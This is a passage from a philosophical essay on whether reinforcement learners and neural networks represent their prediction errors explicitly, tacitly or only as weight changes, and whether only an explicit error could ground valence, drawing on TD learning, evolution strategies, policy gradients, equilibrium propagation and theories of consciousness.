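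Other recent work also concerns reward or value more than error. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025), a linear readout of Llama 3.1 8B's activations distinguished correct from incorrect reasoning about 80% of the time. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) gave a model its own earlier stories with a score for each. Many of the model's attention heads (the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier text) attended more to the high-scoring stories, and others to the low-scoring ones. A head can follow the score in this way without comparing it with a prediction.

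*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) tests more directly whether a model uses the information in its activations. Its main experiment kept the text the same and changed only the model's cache, which stores intermediate results from earlier tokens for use in processing later ones. Valence-related differences in the cache reliably affected the model's choices, and larger differences had larger effects. So language models can act on internal states that don't appear in the text, but the experiment doesn't show that these states are errors.

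### When no error feature turns up

A network may be correcting errors even if a thorough search finds no error feature in it. Lewis Smith's 2024 essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* explains why. Smith considers it well supported that networks represent many features as directions in activation space. He questions the strong hypothesis that they represent all or nearly all features this way, so that a large enough catalogue of directions would completely describe what the network computes.

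Smith's main objection comes from Dennett. A network could have a feature for the rule for how knights move in chess, but it could also make legal knight moves using many circuits and heuristics, none of which represents the rule. Similarly, the chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because it searched 200 moves ahead and the positions after the first move were better on average. The preference is real, but the reasons for it may not be readable anywhere in the system.

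A network can also correct a prediction without calculating the error, δ. Suppose one unit holds the prediction 0.4, another holds the target 0.65, and the next layer updates the prediction by taking a weighted average of the two. A dictionary of this network's features would contain a prediction and a target but no error. If the network uses the same two weights for every state, damage to them would disrupt every correction, so by Davies's test the network has tacit knowledge of how to correct a prediction.

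Researchers can also miss an error feature that exists. They often label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Smith points out that this works badly for intermediate results such as the counter in a program's loop, which corresponds to nothing in the input or output. An error is also an intermediate result, and the texts that produce large errors may have nothing obvious in common. Demircan and colleagues avoided this problem because they knew which quantity they were looking for, but that only works if researchers have guessed the learning rule correctly. Autoencoders may also fail to recover an error feature, because large errors should be rare in a network that predicts well, and in the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, autoencoders recovered little besides the most common features.

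Smith later wrote, in a review posted with the essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, that he should have been more confident and said the hypothesis *is* wrong. He now thinks a version of Ryle's regress always ruled out the idea that a network understands a concept by activating a feature for it, since we would still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. By the same argument, a direction that varies with δ represents an error only because of how the rest of the network uses it.

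## Errors that show up only as changes in weights

A learner can correct a prediction without calculating the error, and once the correction is over, the error may have left nothing behind except a slightly different weight. Multiplying out the temporal-difference update gives a rule that does this:

V(s) ← (1 − α)V(s) + α(r + γV(s'))

This is the blend from the first worked example, 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.425, and no step in it calculates 0.25, the difference between 0.65 and 0.4. Every later prediction will also be the same as under the original rule. Similarly, if we replace one litre of water in a ten-litre tank at 40 degrees with a litre at 65, the tank settles at 42.5 degrees. It has warmed by a tenth of the 25-degree difference, although nothing in it measured that difference.

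After the step, the program discards the target and overwrites the old prediction, so only the 0.425 remains.

### Working back from a weight to an error

If a weight rises from 0.4 to 0.425 and the learning rate is 0.1, dividing the change by the learning rate gives the error, δ = 0.25. The learning rate is necessary because a change of 0.025 also fits δ = 0.5 at half the rate. The old weight is necessary too, because a weight that fell from 0.45 after an error of −0.25 would also now be 0.425. The current weight alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether the outcome was better or worse than predicted.

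In a larger network, a weight's change also depends on the activation of the unit it comes from. If that activation is 0.5 instead of 1, an error of 0.25 moves the weight by only 0.0125. Some optimizers further weaken the link between error and weight change. Adam, one of the most widely used, divides each weight's gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. On the first update, only the current gradient is available, so the weight moves by almost exactly the learning rate whether the error was 0.25 or 0.5, and the change shows the error's direction but not its size.

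An engineer with saved copies of the weights and the training settings could sometimes get around these problems, but the network usually can't because it has no copy of its old weights. On Kirsh's measure, the engineer may need only one division to recover a past error that the network can't recover.

### Errors without changes, and changes without errors

Whether errors change a weight can depend on when the program applies its updates. Programs often average the updates from a batch of examples before they change any weight. Suppose the agent visits s twice, predicts 0.4 both times, and the targets turn out to be 0.9 and −0.1. The errors are +0.5 and −0.5, their average is 0, and the weight stays at 0.4. The program may have stored each error in a variable, but the weight is the same as if both predictions had been correct. If the program had updated after each visit instead, the weight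 would have risen to 0.45 and then fallen to 0.395, because the second error would have been −0.55.

Momentum has the opposite effect and can change a weight when the current error is zero. A program with momentum adds a fraction of its previous update, often 0.9, to each new one, which smooths out learning. If the last update was 0.025 and the next error is 0, the weight still rises by 0.0225, from 0.425 to 0.4475, which makes a correct prediction wrong. An earlier error caused this change, and the program explicitly records the update that the error produced.

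Weight decay changes weights without using an error. At each update, the program shrinks every weight by a small fraction to stop the weights from growing too large. With a decay of 1%, a weight of 0.425 becomes 0.42075 even if the agent has never made a mistake.

Some learning rules have no target. In Hebbian learning, a connection gets stronger whenever the two units it joins are active together. Oja's rule adds a term that stops such weights from growing without limit. It changes the weight w between an input x and an output y by η(xy − y²w), where η is the learning rate. If x is 1 and w is 0.4, then y is 0.4, and with η = 0.1 the weight rises by 0.0336. Although this expression seems to contain no error, it can be rewritten as ηy(x − yw), where x − yw looks just like an error, with x as the actual input and yw as its reconstruction from the output.

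Rearranging a formula can remove the error term from a learning rule, or produce one in a rule that seemed to have none. To tell whether a learner makes errors, we have to ask whether it predicts or aims at anything. The TD learner makes errors under either formula, because the agent uses V(s) as a prediction. Whether it also calculates them depends on the steps it carries out.

### Evolution strategies

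An evolution strategy improves a network by trying out random variants of it. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) used one to train networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Their program makes each variant by adding different random noise to the network's weights, runs the variant for a whole episode and records one number, its total reward. It then adds all the noise patterns to the original weights, each in proportion to its variant's total reward.

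Suppose a network has a single weight of 0.4, and the program tests two variants with weights of 0.5 and 0.3. Each variant pulls the weight toward its own value in proportion to its score. If the 0.5 variant scores 3 and the 0.3 variant scores 1, the upward pull is three times as strong as the downward one, and the weight rises. If both score 3, the pulls cancel. The program has no value function, so it doesn't compare scores with predictions, and it doesn't use backpropagation. With 1,440 parallel workers, it still took under 10 minutes to learn to make a simulated humanoid walk. It also matched a standard algorithm on most Atari games, though it used 3 to 10 times as much data.

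Subtracting the original network's score from every variant's score would leave the average update unchanged, because the noise averages to zero. Salimans and colleagues can therefore interpret the method as estimating how much better or worse each variant is than the original. But the program never does this subtraction, and it doesn't run the original network to get a score.

A later version does subtract the average score. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) trained language models with billions of weights, using only 30 variants at a time. Before each update, the program subtracts the average score of the 30 variants from each score and divides by the standard deviation. A variant that scores 0.7 when the average is 0.5 gets +0.2 before the division. On a number puzzle, the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model rose from 10.0% to 60.5%, compared with 32.5%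 for the best of the reinforcement learning methods they tried.

I don't think this number is an error in the sense used here, even though it has a sign and is stored in memory. The program calculates the average, 0.5, only after every variant has run, so 0.5 was neither a prediction nor a target. The supposed error is also hard to attribute to any particular network. The program removes the noise after each test, so the variant that scored 0.7 no longer exists when the update happens, and the updated network hasn't run yet.

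*Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) uses the same kind of update, with normalized scores, to train language models on mathematical reasoning. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) applies evolution strategies to pretraining as well and finds that this requires large populations.

### Policy gradients without a predicted baseline

Policy gradient methods directly change the probabilities of actions. One example is the actor in the earlier actor-critic learner, which multiplies its updates by δ. Another is REINFORCE, which can multiply its updates by the reward instead.

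Suppose going left always earns a reward of 0.6, going right always earns 0.2, and the actor chooses each half the time. With a learning rate of 1, going right raises the score for right by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, even though it was the worse choice. Going left lowers the score for right by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. On average, the score for right falls by 0.1 per step, so the actor still learns to go left.

Now suppose a critic predicts a reward of 0.4 and the program subtracts this from the reward before each update. The multiplier is now −0.2 for going right and +0.2 for going left, so either choice lowers the score for right by 0.1. The average change is the same as before, but the individual changes no longer vary. The subtracted number is usually called a baseline. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) explains that a baseline reduces the variance of the updates without biasing them, as long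 as it doesn't depend on the response the model gave. Using the reward prediction error instead of the reward makes this kind of learning more efficient but doesn't change the average direction of the updates.

Language models that learn to reason often get a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that REINFORCE without a baseline then amounts to supervised learning on the model's own correct answers. Wrong answers don't change the weights. An error measured against a target reward of 1 therefore can't drive this learning, because that error would be −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, and the weights would change only when it was 0.

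Learning only from success can work well. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that training only on rewarded answers was competitive with PPO and GRPO, which both use baselines. PPO trains a critic to predict the reward. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and subtracts their average score from each, so if one of four answers is correct, it gets +0.75 and the others get −0.25, before rescaling. Like the average in Qiu and colleagues' program, this average is calculated after the answers are scored, so it is not a prediction. According to Davis and Recht, GRPO has in effect much the same objective as REINFORCE. REINFORCE increases the average probability of a correct answer, and GRPO increases approximately the arcsine of the square root of that probability. Both are highest when the model always answers correctly.

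Even without a baseline, these learners calculate an error about which action or word came next, but not about the reward. In the example with left and right, the reward of 0.2 was multiplied by 0.5, which is the difference between 1 and the probability the actor assigned to the action it took. A language model has a similar difference for each word it produces, and backpropagation turns these differences into stored error values.

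### Equilibrium propagation

Backpropagation needs a separate backward pass to compute its error values, and it is hard to see how a brain could carry one out. *Equilibrium Propagation* (Scellier and Bengio, 2016) proposed a method without this pass. Its networks have connections that are equally strong in both directions, and the activations influence each other until they settle into a stable state.

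In the free phase, the network receives an input and settles, and its output is the prediction. In the second phase, a weak force β(target − output) pulls the output towards the target, where β is a small number that sets the strength of the pull. The disturbance spreads back through the network until the network settles again. For each phase, the learning rule multiplies the activations of the two units connected by the weight. It then subtracts the free-phase product from the second-phase product, divides by β, and changes the weight in proportion to the result.

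A linear network with one input of 1 and one weight of 0.4 settles at an output of 0.4. If the target is 0.65 and β is 0.1, the output settles at about 0.4227 in the second phase. Dividing the difference of about 0.0227 by β gives about 0.227, a little less than the true error of 0.25. With β = 0.01 the result is about 0.2475, and it approaches 0.25 as β gets smaller. Scellier and Bengio proved that, in this limit, the rule also performs gradient descent on the squared error in larger networks. They trained networks with one to three hidden layers to recognise handwritten digits. The networks made no mistakes on the training images and got 2–3% of new images wrong.

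This learner clearly makes errors, since its output misses its target. It is less clear whether anything represents those errors. Scellier and Bengio describe errors as "implicitly propagated", and *Generalization of Equilibrium Propagation to Vector Field Dynamics* (2018) states that the method doesn't compute explicit error derivatives. But *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) describes the shift between the two stable states as encoding an error signal.

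The disagreement is partly about whether to look for the error in the activations or in how fast they change. When the second phase begins, the output in the small network starts to rise at a rate of 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, which is β times the error. *Equivalence of Equilibrium Propagation and Recurrent Backpropagation* (2017) extends this to the whole network, showing that throughout the second phase the activations change at rates that match the error derivatives a version of backpropagation would calculate. The error is therefore present in these rates, even if no unit's activation stands for it.

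Whether the error is explicit depends on what the connections respond to, and Scellier and Bengio suggest two possibilities. A connection might respond to the rate of change during the second phase, and so read the error directly. Or it might weaken in proportion to the activity in the free phase and strengthen in proportion to the activity in the second. The difference between the phases then appears only as the net change in the weight, so the connection corrects the error without reading it, much like the rewritten TD rule.

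### Superposed storage

Connectionists hold that trained networks store what they have learned superpositionally, in shared weights. Opie (1998), in *Consciousness*, illustrates this with NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text. It had 203 input units, 80 hidden units, 26 output units and about 18,000 connections. It learned 79 correspondences between letters and sounds. Each correspondence activated about 15 hidden units, so most hidden units, and the weights connected to them, had to serve many correspondences.

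NETtalk also spread each error across many weights. The network read seven characters at a time, with one active input unit for each. Correcting the sound of one letter could therefore change 7 × 80 weights in the first layer and 80 × 26 in the second, or 2,640 in total. Each of these weights also changed slightly in response to many other errors, and stored only the sum of these changes.

One can still argue that weights store individual errors. The earlier network, with two inputs and weights of 2 and 1, had to learn to give 5 instead of 1 for the inputs 1 and −1, so its error was 4. With a learning rate of 0.5, one update changes the weights by +2 and −2, to 4 and −1. A second device could keep the old weights and store the inputs (1, −1) together with the error times the learning rate, which is 2. It would multiply each new input by the corresponding stored one, add up the products, multiply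 the sum by 2 and add the result to the answer given by the old weights. For (1, −1) this gives 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. For (1, 1) the products cancel, and the answer is still 3. The device and the retrained network give the same answer for every pair of inputs.

Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, show that any linear layer trained by gradient descent has an equivalent form that stores every training input with its scaled error. Nothing stored in this form is forgotten, and the only limit is on retrieval. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, conclude that linear layers "effectively memorize their experienced error patterns". They find this intriguing because errors are also particularly salient in human memory.

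But the proof is about what the layer and the device produce, not what they contain. Suppose another network also starts with weights of 2 and 1, and makes an error of +4 for the inputs (1, 0) and then −4 for (0, 1). Its first weight rises by 2 and its second falls by 2, so it also ends up with 4 and −1. The two networks now have the same weights and will behave identically, but they made different errors, so we can't tell from the weights which errors occurred. Irie and colleagues acknowledge that a layer has more than one equivalent device. Their device also needs a record of every training example, which makes it impractical for large models.

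The errors that cancelled in the batch are an even clearer case. The list would include both +0.5 and −0.5, but they came with the same input, so their effects cancel. The weight is the same as if neither error had occurred, so no method could recover them from the weight.

Errors can get lost even when contents don't share weights. If each state has its own input unit and its own weight, errors about one state don't affect the predictions for another, but each new error about a state s still combines with all the earlier errors about s in the same weight.

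### What "tacit" applies to

The update rule is the best candidate for tacit knowledge of how to correct errors. Like the calculator's ability to add, it is built into how the system works. A learner that uses the rewritten rule corrects its predictions without consulting a description of how to do it and without calculating δ. The rule also passes Davies's test, because a single fault that reversed the sign of α would spoil the correction for every state.

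Cummins would object that the learner only executes the rule. The tank of water suggests a similar worry, since it mixes old and new in the same proportions, but nobody would say it knows how to correct errors. One difference is that the learner uses its average to make predictions, which a faulty rule would make worse, while the tank doesn't predict anything.

Even if the rule is know-how, it doesn't represent the particular error of 0.25, because it is the same before and after the error and would have been the same if the error had been −0.25. The rule also needn't be part of the network. If a company releases the weights without the training program, they contain the results of the corrections but not the ability to make them.

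The changed weight depends on the particular error, but it seems more accurate to call it a trace of the error than a representation of it, as a scar is a trace of a wound. A doctor may be able to infer something about the wound from the scar, but the body doesn't use the scar to detect the injury. Similarly, the weight is 0.425 and not 0.4 because of the error, but no part of the learner uses the weight to determine what the error was. A weight is often a worse trace than a scar, because the changes caused by different errors can cancel out, and weight decay can change a weight even when there was no error.

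A weight change, unlike a scar, has a purpose. The learner makes it to correct an error so that the next prediction will be better, which doesn't require a record of the error. A program could use the change as a record if it saved its old weights and compared them with the new ones to find out where it had been wrong. The result of that comparison would be an explicit representation of the change.

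The remaining possibility is that the weight represents the corrected value, which fits how the learner uses it. Whenever the agent is in s, the weight produces a prediction of 0.425, and the agent may choose badly if that prediction is wrong. The prediction's accuracy does not depend on how the weight reached 0.425. A weight that rose from 0.4 and one that fell from 0.45 represent the same value, although the errors that produced them had opposite signs.

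"Tacit" may not be the best word for this. A value in a table is explicit, and a value in a network's weights is potentially explicit, because the network can produce it as an activation. Opie argues, however, that the distinction between tacit and potentially explicit representation collapses in neural networks. A conventional computer can store data separately from the operations that use them, but a network's weights both store what it can produce and determine how it produces it. We can therefore describe the weight of 0.425 as tacit know-how about predicting or as a stored prediction. Either way, it concerns the reward to expect from s, not the error that changed the weight.

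## The argument that only an explicit error could ground valence

A weight that an error has raised from 0.4 to 0.425 stays at 0.425 whether the agent is in state s, somewhere else or switched off. Pains and pleasures often come and go within seconds. This contrast suggests an argument that an error can make a state good or bad only if the system represents the error explicitly:

1. Whatever grounds a valenced state must be occurring in the system at that time.
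2. It must have a sign and a size, and it must be able to influence choice, attention and learning together.
3. Only a token that several processes can readily use meets these conditions.
4. Implicit and tacit errors are not such tokens.

If the premises are true, any error that grounds valence must be explicit, but it doesn't follow that explicit errors ground valence. Premise 2 excludes the δ of an ordinary actor-critic learner, because only the update rules use it. An agent that receives its own δ as an extra input comes closer to satisfying the premise.

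### Occurring states and standing states

Pober, in *Non-Experiential Evaluation*, gives a reason to accept premise 1. Affect, which includes pleasure and pain, is by definition occurrent, meaning that it happens at a particular time. An animal's learned reward values are standing states, which it keeps while it sleeps or attends to something else, so affect can't store them. To keep its evaluations consistent by affect alone, an animal would have to go on feeling the value of every kind of thing it had ever encountered, which animals clearly don't do.

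One objection is that the past may help determine what a state represents. On Millikan's account, a beaver's tail slap means what it does partly because of what happened to earlier beavers. If a pain is bad because of what it represents, some of what makes it bad may have happened long before the animal was born.

The premise can be weakened to allow for this. History may explain why a certain pattern of firing means that something is bad, but the history is the same before, during and after the pain. Something else has to explain why the animal is in pain now, and the obvious candidate is that the pattern is occurring. Weights can contribute in the same way, by determining how the system responds to its current activations, but a weight that stays the same all day can't by itself explain a pain that lasts a minute.

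### One state with three effects

Premise 2 draws on the roles that Carruthers assigns to valence. A cook who picks up a hot pan puts it down, looks at the burnt hand and takes more care next time. The badness of the pain seems to contribute to all three responses. Valence also helps people plan. They imagine their options, respond to each with a positive or negative feeling, and generally choose the one with the highest overall valence, unless it conflicts with a goal they already have.

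Carruthers notes that largely distinct networks in the brain process positive and negative valence. People can compare the two and trade them off, but the two don't lie on a single scale with a zero in the middle. Values of δ do lie on such a scale, so if an unexpected reward of 0.5 and an unexpected penalty of 0.5 arrive on the same step, δ is 0, just as it would be if nothing unexpected had happened. A runner who wins a race with a twisted ankle, however, may feel both delight and pain rather than nothing. So if an error grounds valence in people, it may have to be a pair of errors, one for good outcomes and one for bad, rather than a single signed error.

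It is also doubtful that a valenced state *must* have all three effects. Carruthers describes affective states as a cluster kind, whose members tend to share certain properties because something keeps those properties together. Most birds fly, for example, but a penguin is still a bird. Similarly, a state that influenced choice and attention but not learning might still have valence. A defender could reply that premise 2 describes what valence does in a system that is working normally. That answers counterexamples involving damage, but not the possibility of a healthy animal in which different states produce the three effects.

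A state can have the right effects without guaranteeing that anyone feels anything. Pober describes an experiment by Piotr Winkielman, Kent Berridge and Julia Wilbarger, who showed people happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. Thirsty participants then poured themselves more of a fruit drink than a control group did if the faces were happy, and less if they were angry. None of them reported any change in how they felt. In a second experiment, thirsty participants took only a sip, and rated the drink as tastier and worth more money after happy faces. If these reactions had valence without being felt, the four premises can at most be about valence in general, and felt valence would require something more.

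### Three separate subtractions

The case for premise 3 is that a shared token keeps a system's responses consistent. If the system calculates the error once and every process reads the result, then choice, attention and learning all respond to an error of the same sign and size.

But they could do so without a shared token. Suppose the network's activations include the target of 0.65 and the prediction of 0.4, and three processes each use both numbers:

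- Learning blends them into a new prediction of 0.425, as in the rewritten update rule.
- Choice uses twice the target minus twice the prediction, 1.3 − 0.8 = 0.5.
- Attention uses four times the target minus four times the prediction, 2.6 − 1.6 = 1.

The three processes would have got the same results by multiplying a stored δ of 0.25 by 0.1, 2 and 4 (and, for learning, adding the product to the old prediction). If the target drops to 0.3, the prediction falls to 0.39, and the other two results become −0.2 and −0.4. The three responses always reflect the same difference between target and prediction, in both sign and size, although no part of the system holds the error.

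A defender of premise 3 could say that the target and the prediction together are the token, since each process can get the error from them in one step. Kirsh's measure supports this. But then premise 4 is false, because on Dennett's definition an error that the system hasn't calculated is not explicit. The argument seems stronger than it is because "explicit" can mean easy to use, which makes premise 3 more plausible, or having its own token, which makes premise 4 more plausible.

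| | Explicit means having its own token (Dennett) | Explicit means usable with little computation (Kirsh) |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 3 | Doubtful: separate subtractions can have the same effects | Plausible |
| Premise 4, for a difference between current activations | True, if the system hasn't calculated it | False: one weighted sum is enough |
| Premise 4, for an error that left only a changed weight | True | True: the system usually can't recover the error |

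Premise 4 also has difficulty with tacit states that come and go, like the weekend program of Dennett's lift. Suppose that after a run of bad outcomes a robot switches to a cautious mode in which it moves slowly, watches for obstacles and learns faster from its losses. Nothing in the robot needs to mean "things are going badly", but the mode, rather like a bad mood, is occurring now and affects choice, attention and learning together.

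The mode has a direction but no size, so it doesn't quite satisfy premise 2. The robot's designer could add a dial that sets the degree of caution from 0 to 1. All three processes would then respond to its setting, and it would be hard to deny that the dial was a token they read. So a tacit state may satisfy the other conditions only by becoming something close to an explicit one. In any case, the mode reflects how a whole series of steps has gone, not the error on a single step.

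### O'Brien and Opie's theory of consciousness

O'Brien and Opie's theory is the closest precedent for the argument, although it is about conscious experience in general, not valence. They propose that each experience is identical to an explicit representation in the brain. They call this a vehicle theory because it explains experience by what the brain's representations are, whereas process theories explain it by what representations do, such as which other parts of the brain they influence.

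They use Dennett's categories to argue that a vehicle theory wouldn't work if the brain were like a conventional computer. In such a computer, a conclusion that is only potentially explicit has no effects until the machine writes it down as a symbol. Since much of human thought and learning is unconscious, a brain that worked this way would need a great many unconscious symbols, so explicitness couldn't be what makes a state conscious. In a neural network, everything stored in the weights helps to shape the response to an input without first becoming a pattern of activation. The weights can therefore account for unconscious thought and learning, and experiences can be the activation patterns that the weights produce.

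O'Brien and Opie count only stable patterns of activation as explicit, because until a network settles, its activations change too quickly to form a definite pattern with a fixed content. They think this also explains why there is no experience in dreamless sleep, when neurons still fire but at random.

The brain has many networks, so on this theory a person has many separate experiences at once. O'Brien and Opie cite a woman who lost the ability to see movement after damage to one part of her cortex. Tea looked frozen to her as she poured it, but the rest of her vision seemed normal. It is as if that part of the cortex had been producing one element of her experience by itself.

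If the theory is right, when a network in the brain settles into a pattern meaning "0.25 better than predicted", that pattern is an experience with that content. A changed weight doesn't produce an experience, and neither does a difference the brain could calculate but hasn't. This conclusion is much like that of the four-premise argument, but O'Brien and Opie don't rely on premise 3. They hold that a pattern can be an experience even if it has no effects outside its own network.

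They prefer a vehicle theory mainly because experiences seem to affect what we do. Dennett's process theory, as they read it, implies that a pain consists of the reactions we would normally say it causes. If a pain is instead a pattern with a nature of its own, it can cause those reactions.

### Objections to the theory

The theory implies that the brain has no unconscious explicit representations, which goes against a good deal of evidence. O'Brien and Opie question some of that evidence. One patient with blindsight, who had lost part of his visual cortex, insisted that he was guessing when he told Xs from Os in the blind part of his visual field. But he also said that the Xs felt "jagged" and the Os "smooth", so he may have had some experience of them.

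In a commentary published with the article, Marco Zorzi and Carlo Umiltà replied with evidence from a different disorder, neglect. Patients with it behave as if one half of the world, usually the left, didn't exist. In one experiment, pictures on the neglected side made patients respond faster to related pictures on the other side, even though the patients were completely unaware of the first pictures. Weights alone are unlikely to explain this, because the effect depends on which picture has just appeared. The brain seems to have formed a representation of the picture that influenced behaviour without becoming conscious.

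A definition based on function would also allow unconscious states to be explicit. In *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*, Dienes and Perner (1998) define a fact as explicitly represented if an internal state has the function of indicating it. Suppose an experimenter flashes the word "butter" too briefly for someone to notice it. The person becomes more likely to say "butter" when asked to name a milk product, but can't say which word the experimenter flashed. Dienes and Perner suggest that the person explicitly represents the kind of word it was, but not that any such word appeared. Velmans similarly argues that unconscious representations can be well formed and have effects, which makes them explicit in a functional sense.

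These cases are a serious problem for a theory of consciousness but not for the four-premise argument. Valence can be unconscious, so an explicit error that is not felt might still ground valence.

Other critics questioned whether explicitness can be separated from use. Hugh Clapin pointed out that a CD stores all the instruments of an orchestra in the same track, yet seems to represent the music explicitly. If so, superposed storage doesn't prevent weights from being explicit, and the important difference between weights and activation patterns is that the brain can put the patterns to more uses. But that would make the theory a process theory. O'Brien and Opie replied that each activation pattern has a single content, while each weight helps to store many. This difference is real, but it is less clear why it should determine whether a system has an experience.

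Axel Cleeremans and Luis Jiménez objected that the light receptors of the eye can have stable patterns of activity, yet we never become aware of them. Dennett and Chris Westbury asked why a stable pattern that played no part in guiding behaviour should count as an experience. Their objection matters more for valence, because it is hard to see what would make an inert pattern good or bad.

### Theories based on availability

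Kirsh's criterion fits better with theories that tie consciousness to wide availability. In Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, many specialised unconscious processes compete to put their messages into a shared workspace, which broadcasts them throughout the brain. A content is conscious if its vehicle gets into the workspace. In Dennett's later theory, which compares consciousness to fame, a content becomes conscious by lasting long enough to keep influencing what the brain does next. Ned Block uses the term "access-consciousness" for representations that are poised for use in reasoning, action and speech, but he distinguishes access-consciousness from experience.

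Unlike Kirsh's criterion, theories of availability also consider how many processes can use the information, as Clark does with his second dimension.

Suppose a network in someone's brain settles into a stable pattern meaning "0.5 worse than predicted", but an injury has cut every connection leading out of the network. For O'Brien and Opie, the pattern is an experience, even though the person could never report it or act on it. For Baars, it is unconscious because it can't reach the workspace. The four-premise argument gives the same result as Baars's theory, since the pattern can't influence choice, attention or learning and so fails the requirement in premise 2. O'Brien and Opie's theory is therefore a precedent for excluding weights, but for a different reason than premise 3 gives.

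Being available is also different from having effects. For example, an error signal may have just reached the workspace, so that every process could respond to it but none has yet done so. The signal is poised for use, as Block requires, but it does not yet have fame in Dennett's sense, which depends on actual effects. Premise 2 requires only that the state be *able* to influence the three processes, so the signal could already ground valence.

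### What evaluativism and imperativism require

The two leading theories of valence differ in what a system must represent. Carruthers defends evaluativism, which holds that valence represents value. Positive valence represents something as good and negative valence as bad, although the animal needs no concept of goodness. The representation is analogue, so a stronger signal stands for more value, as a taller column of mercury stands for a higher temperature.

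An evaluativist can therefore defend premise 3 even on Dennett's definition. If valence is a magnitude that represents value, the system has to contain that magnitude. Two numbers from which it could be calculated are not enough. But evaluativism requires only an explicit token of value, and it would take a further argument to show that this token has to be an error.

The value also has to be attached to something. On Carruthers's account, valence attaches to what the animal perceives, remembers or imagines, so that the food itself, for example, seems good. A stored δ isn't attached to anything in this way, and the program relies on timing to match it to the right step. Dienes and Perner discuss a game with the same structure, in which a player calls out "cat" or "dog" when someone presents an animal. The word makes the kind of animal explicit but leaves implicit which animal the player is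 talking about.

According to imperativism, valence is a command. In Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward's version, an unpleasant experience includes the command "less of me!" and a pleasant one "more of me!", where "me" is the experience itself. A system might not need a token to give itself such a command. The command could be tacit if the system entered a routine that searches for a way to end its current state, much as the lift enters its weekend program.

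But commands also vary in strength. A toothache can outweigh an itch, and merely being in a routine doesn't determine how strong the command is. So imperativism seems to require at least an explicit measure of urgency. Carruthers argues that it requires more. Valence reliably carries information about what is good or bad for the animal, and this helps explain its role in decisions and learning. On the leading accounts of representation, valence would then represent value even if it were also a command. If that is right, the two theories require much the same kind of token.

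### A compiler that removes valence

The hardest objection to the argument concerns two programs that do the same thing. A compiler translates the code that a programmer writes into instructions for a machine, and it may replace a calculation with an equivalent one that runs faster. Suppose a programmer writes a learner that stores δ = 0.25 and uses it for learning, choice and attention. The compiler replaces these steps with the three separate calculations described earlier, so the program that actually runs never holds 0.25. (Rounding could make the results differ in the last digit, but a program that used exact fractions would avoid this.)

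After compilation, the learner makes the same choices as before, attends to the same things and learns at the same rate. If valence requires an error with its own token, the compiler has removed the learner's valence, and the loss will never show in the learner's behaviour.

Drew McDermott made a similar objection to O'Brien and Opie. A computational explanation describes how each event leads to the next, without reference to what the vehicle is like in itself. McDermott thought that anyone who gives the vehicle itself a further importance has abandoned computational explanation and is moving towards dualism, the view that the mind is something beyond the physical.

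One reply is to accept the result and say that valence depends on how a system works inside as well as on what it does. O'Brien and Opie accept something even stronger. A digital simulation of a neural network stores its activations as lists of numbers, and they deny that it has any experiences, just as a simulated hurricane is not a hurricane. (They would therefore say that the learner had no experiences before the compiler changed it either.)

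The result is compatible with valence having effects. In the original program, the stored δ causes the agent's choices, even though another mechanism could have caused the same ones. Similarly, a battery can be what lights a lamp even if mains electricity would have lit it just as brightly.

It is harder to accept that something as small as a compiler setting the programmer had never heard of could determine whether anything was good or bad for the learner. If the learner could talk, it would also describe the same pleasures and pains in either version, so its reports would be no evidence that it had any.

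Another reply is that the programs differ functionally, because they behave alike only while they work properly. If a fault reverses the sign of the stored δ, learning, choice and attention all go wrong together. In the compiled version, a fault in one calculation leaves the other two unaffected. By a test like Davies's, only the original program has a single state that is the common cause of all three responses.

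This difference is real, but not every such difference can matter to valence. A program that keeps a spare copy of δ also responds differently to faults, yet it would be strange if the copy doubled the learner's pleasure. Anyone who gives this reply therefore has to explain why sharing one token matters. Evaluativists can explain it, because they take valence to be a magnitude. For anyone else, appealing to a shared token comes close to repeating premise 3.

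The remaining reply is to replace premise 3 with a weaker condition. An error might be able to ground valence if the system can easily extract it from its current activity and uses it as an error. Both programs meet this condition, since both hold 0.65 and 0.4 and respond to the difference between them. The condition has to mention use because the sum of the two numbers, or their difference with its sign reversed, is just as easy to extract. The condition allows a difference that no part of the system has calculated, but it still excludes an error whose only remaining trace is a changed weight.

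This seems the best of the three replies, but it only deals with small changes to the program. In principle, an engineer could replace the learner with a table that lists the next action for every possible history. With four possible observations at each step, the table would need about a million entries for histories of ten steps and about 10⁶⁰ for histories of a hundred. The agent would act as if it were learning, but it would contain no predictions or targets, and so no errors for any process to use. Anyone who denies that this agent has valence agrees with the original argument that behaviour isn't enough for valence. They disagree with it only about how much a system's inner workings can change before it loses valence. Kirsh's measure allows more change than Dennett's definition does.

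## Rival views: any learning error is enough, or error is the wrong candidate

Some views are more permissive than any version of the four-premise argument. Berg (2026), in *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, argues that felt valence is the error a system learns from, however the system computes it. Other theorists identify valence with a represented value, or with a running summary of how things have been going, rather than with error.

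### Berg's identity thesis

Berg divides learning into having goals, acting on them, evaluating the outcomes and updating future behaviour. A rat in a maze wants food, turns left or right, finds food or a dead end, and comes to favour the path that worked. Berg holds that feeling is the evaluation as experienced from the inside. Described from outside, the same process is "goal-relative prediction error", a signed measure of how an outcome compares with what the system is trying to achieve. Surprise alone doesn't determine whether the feeling is good or bad, because an agent that hopes for a modest reward and gets a much larger one is very surprised but feels good.

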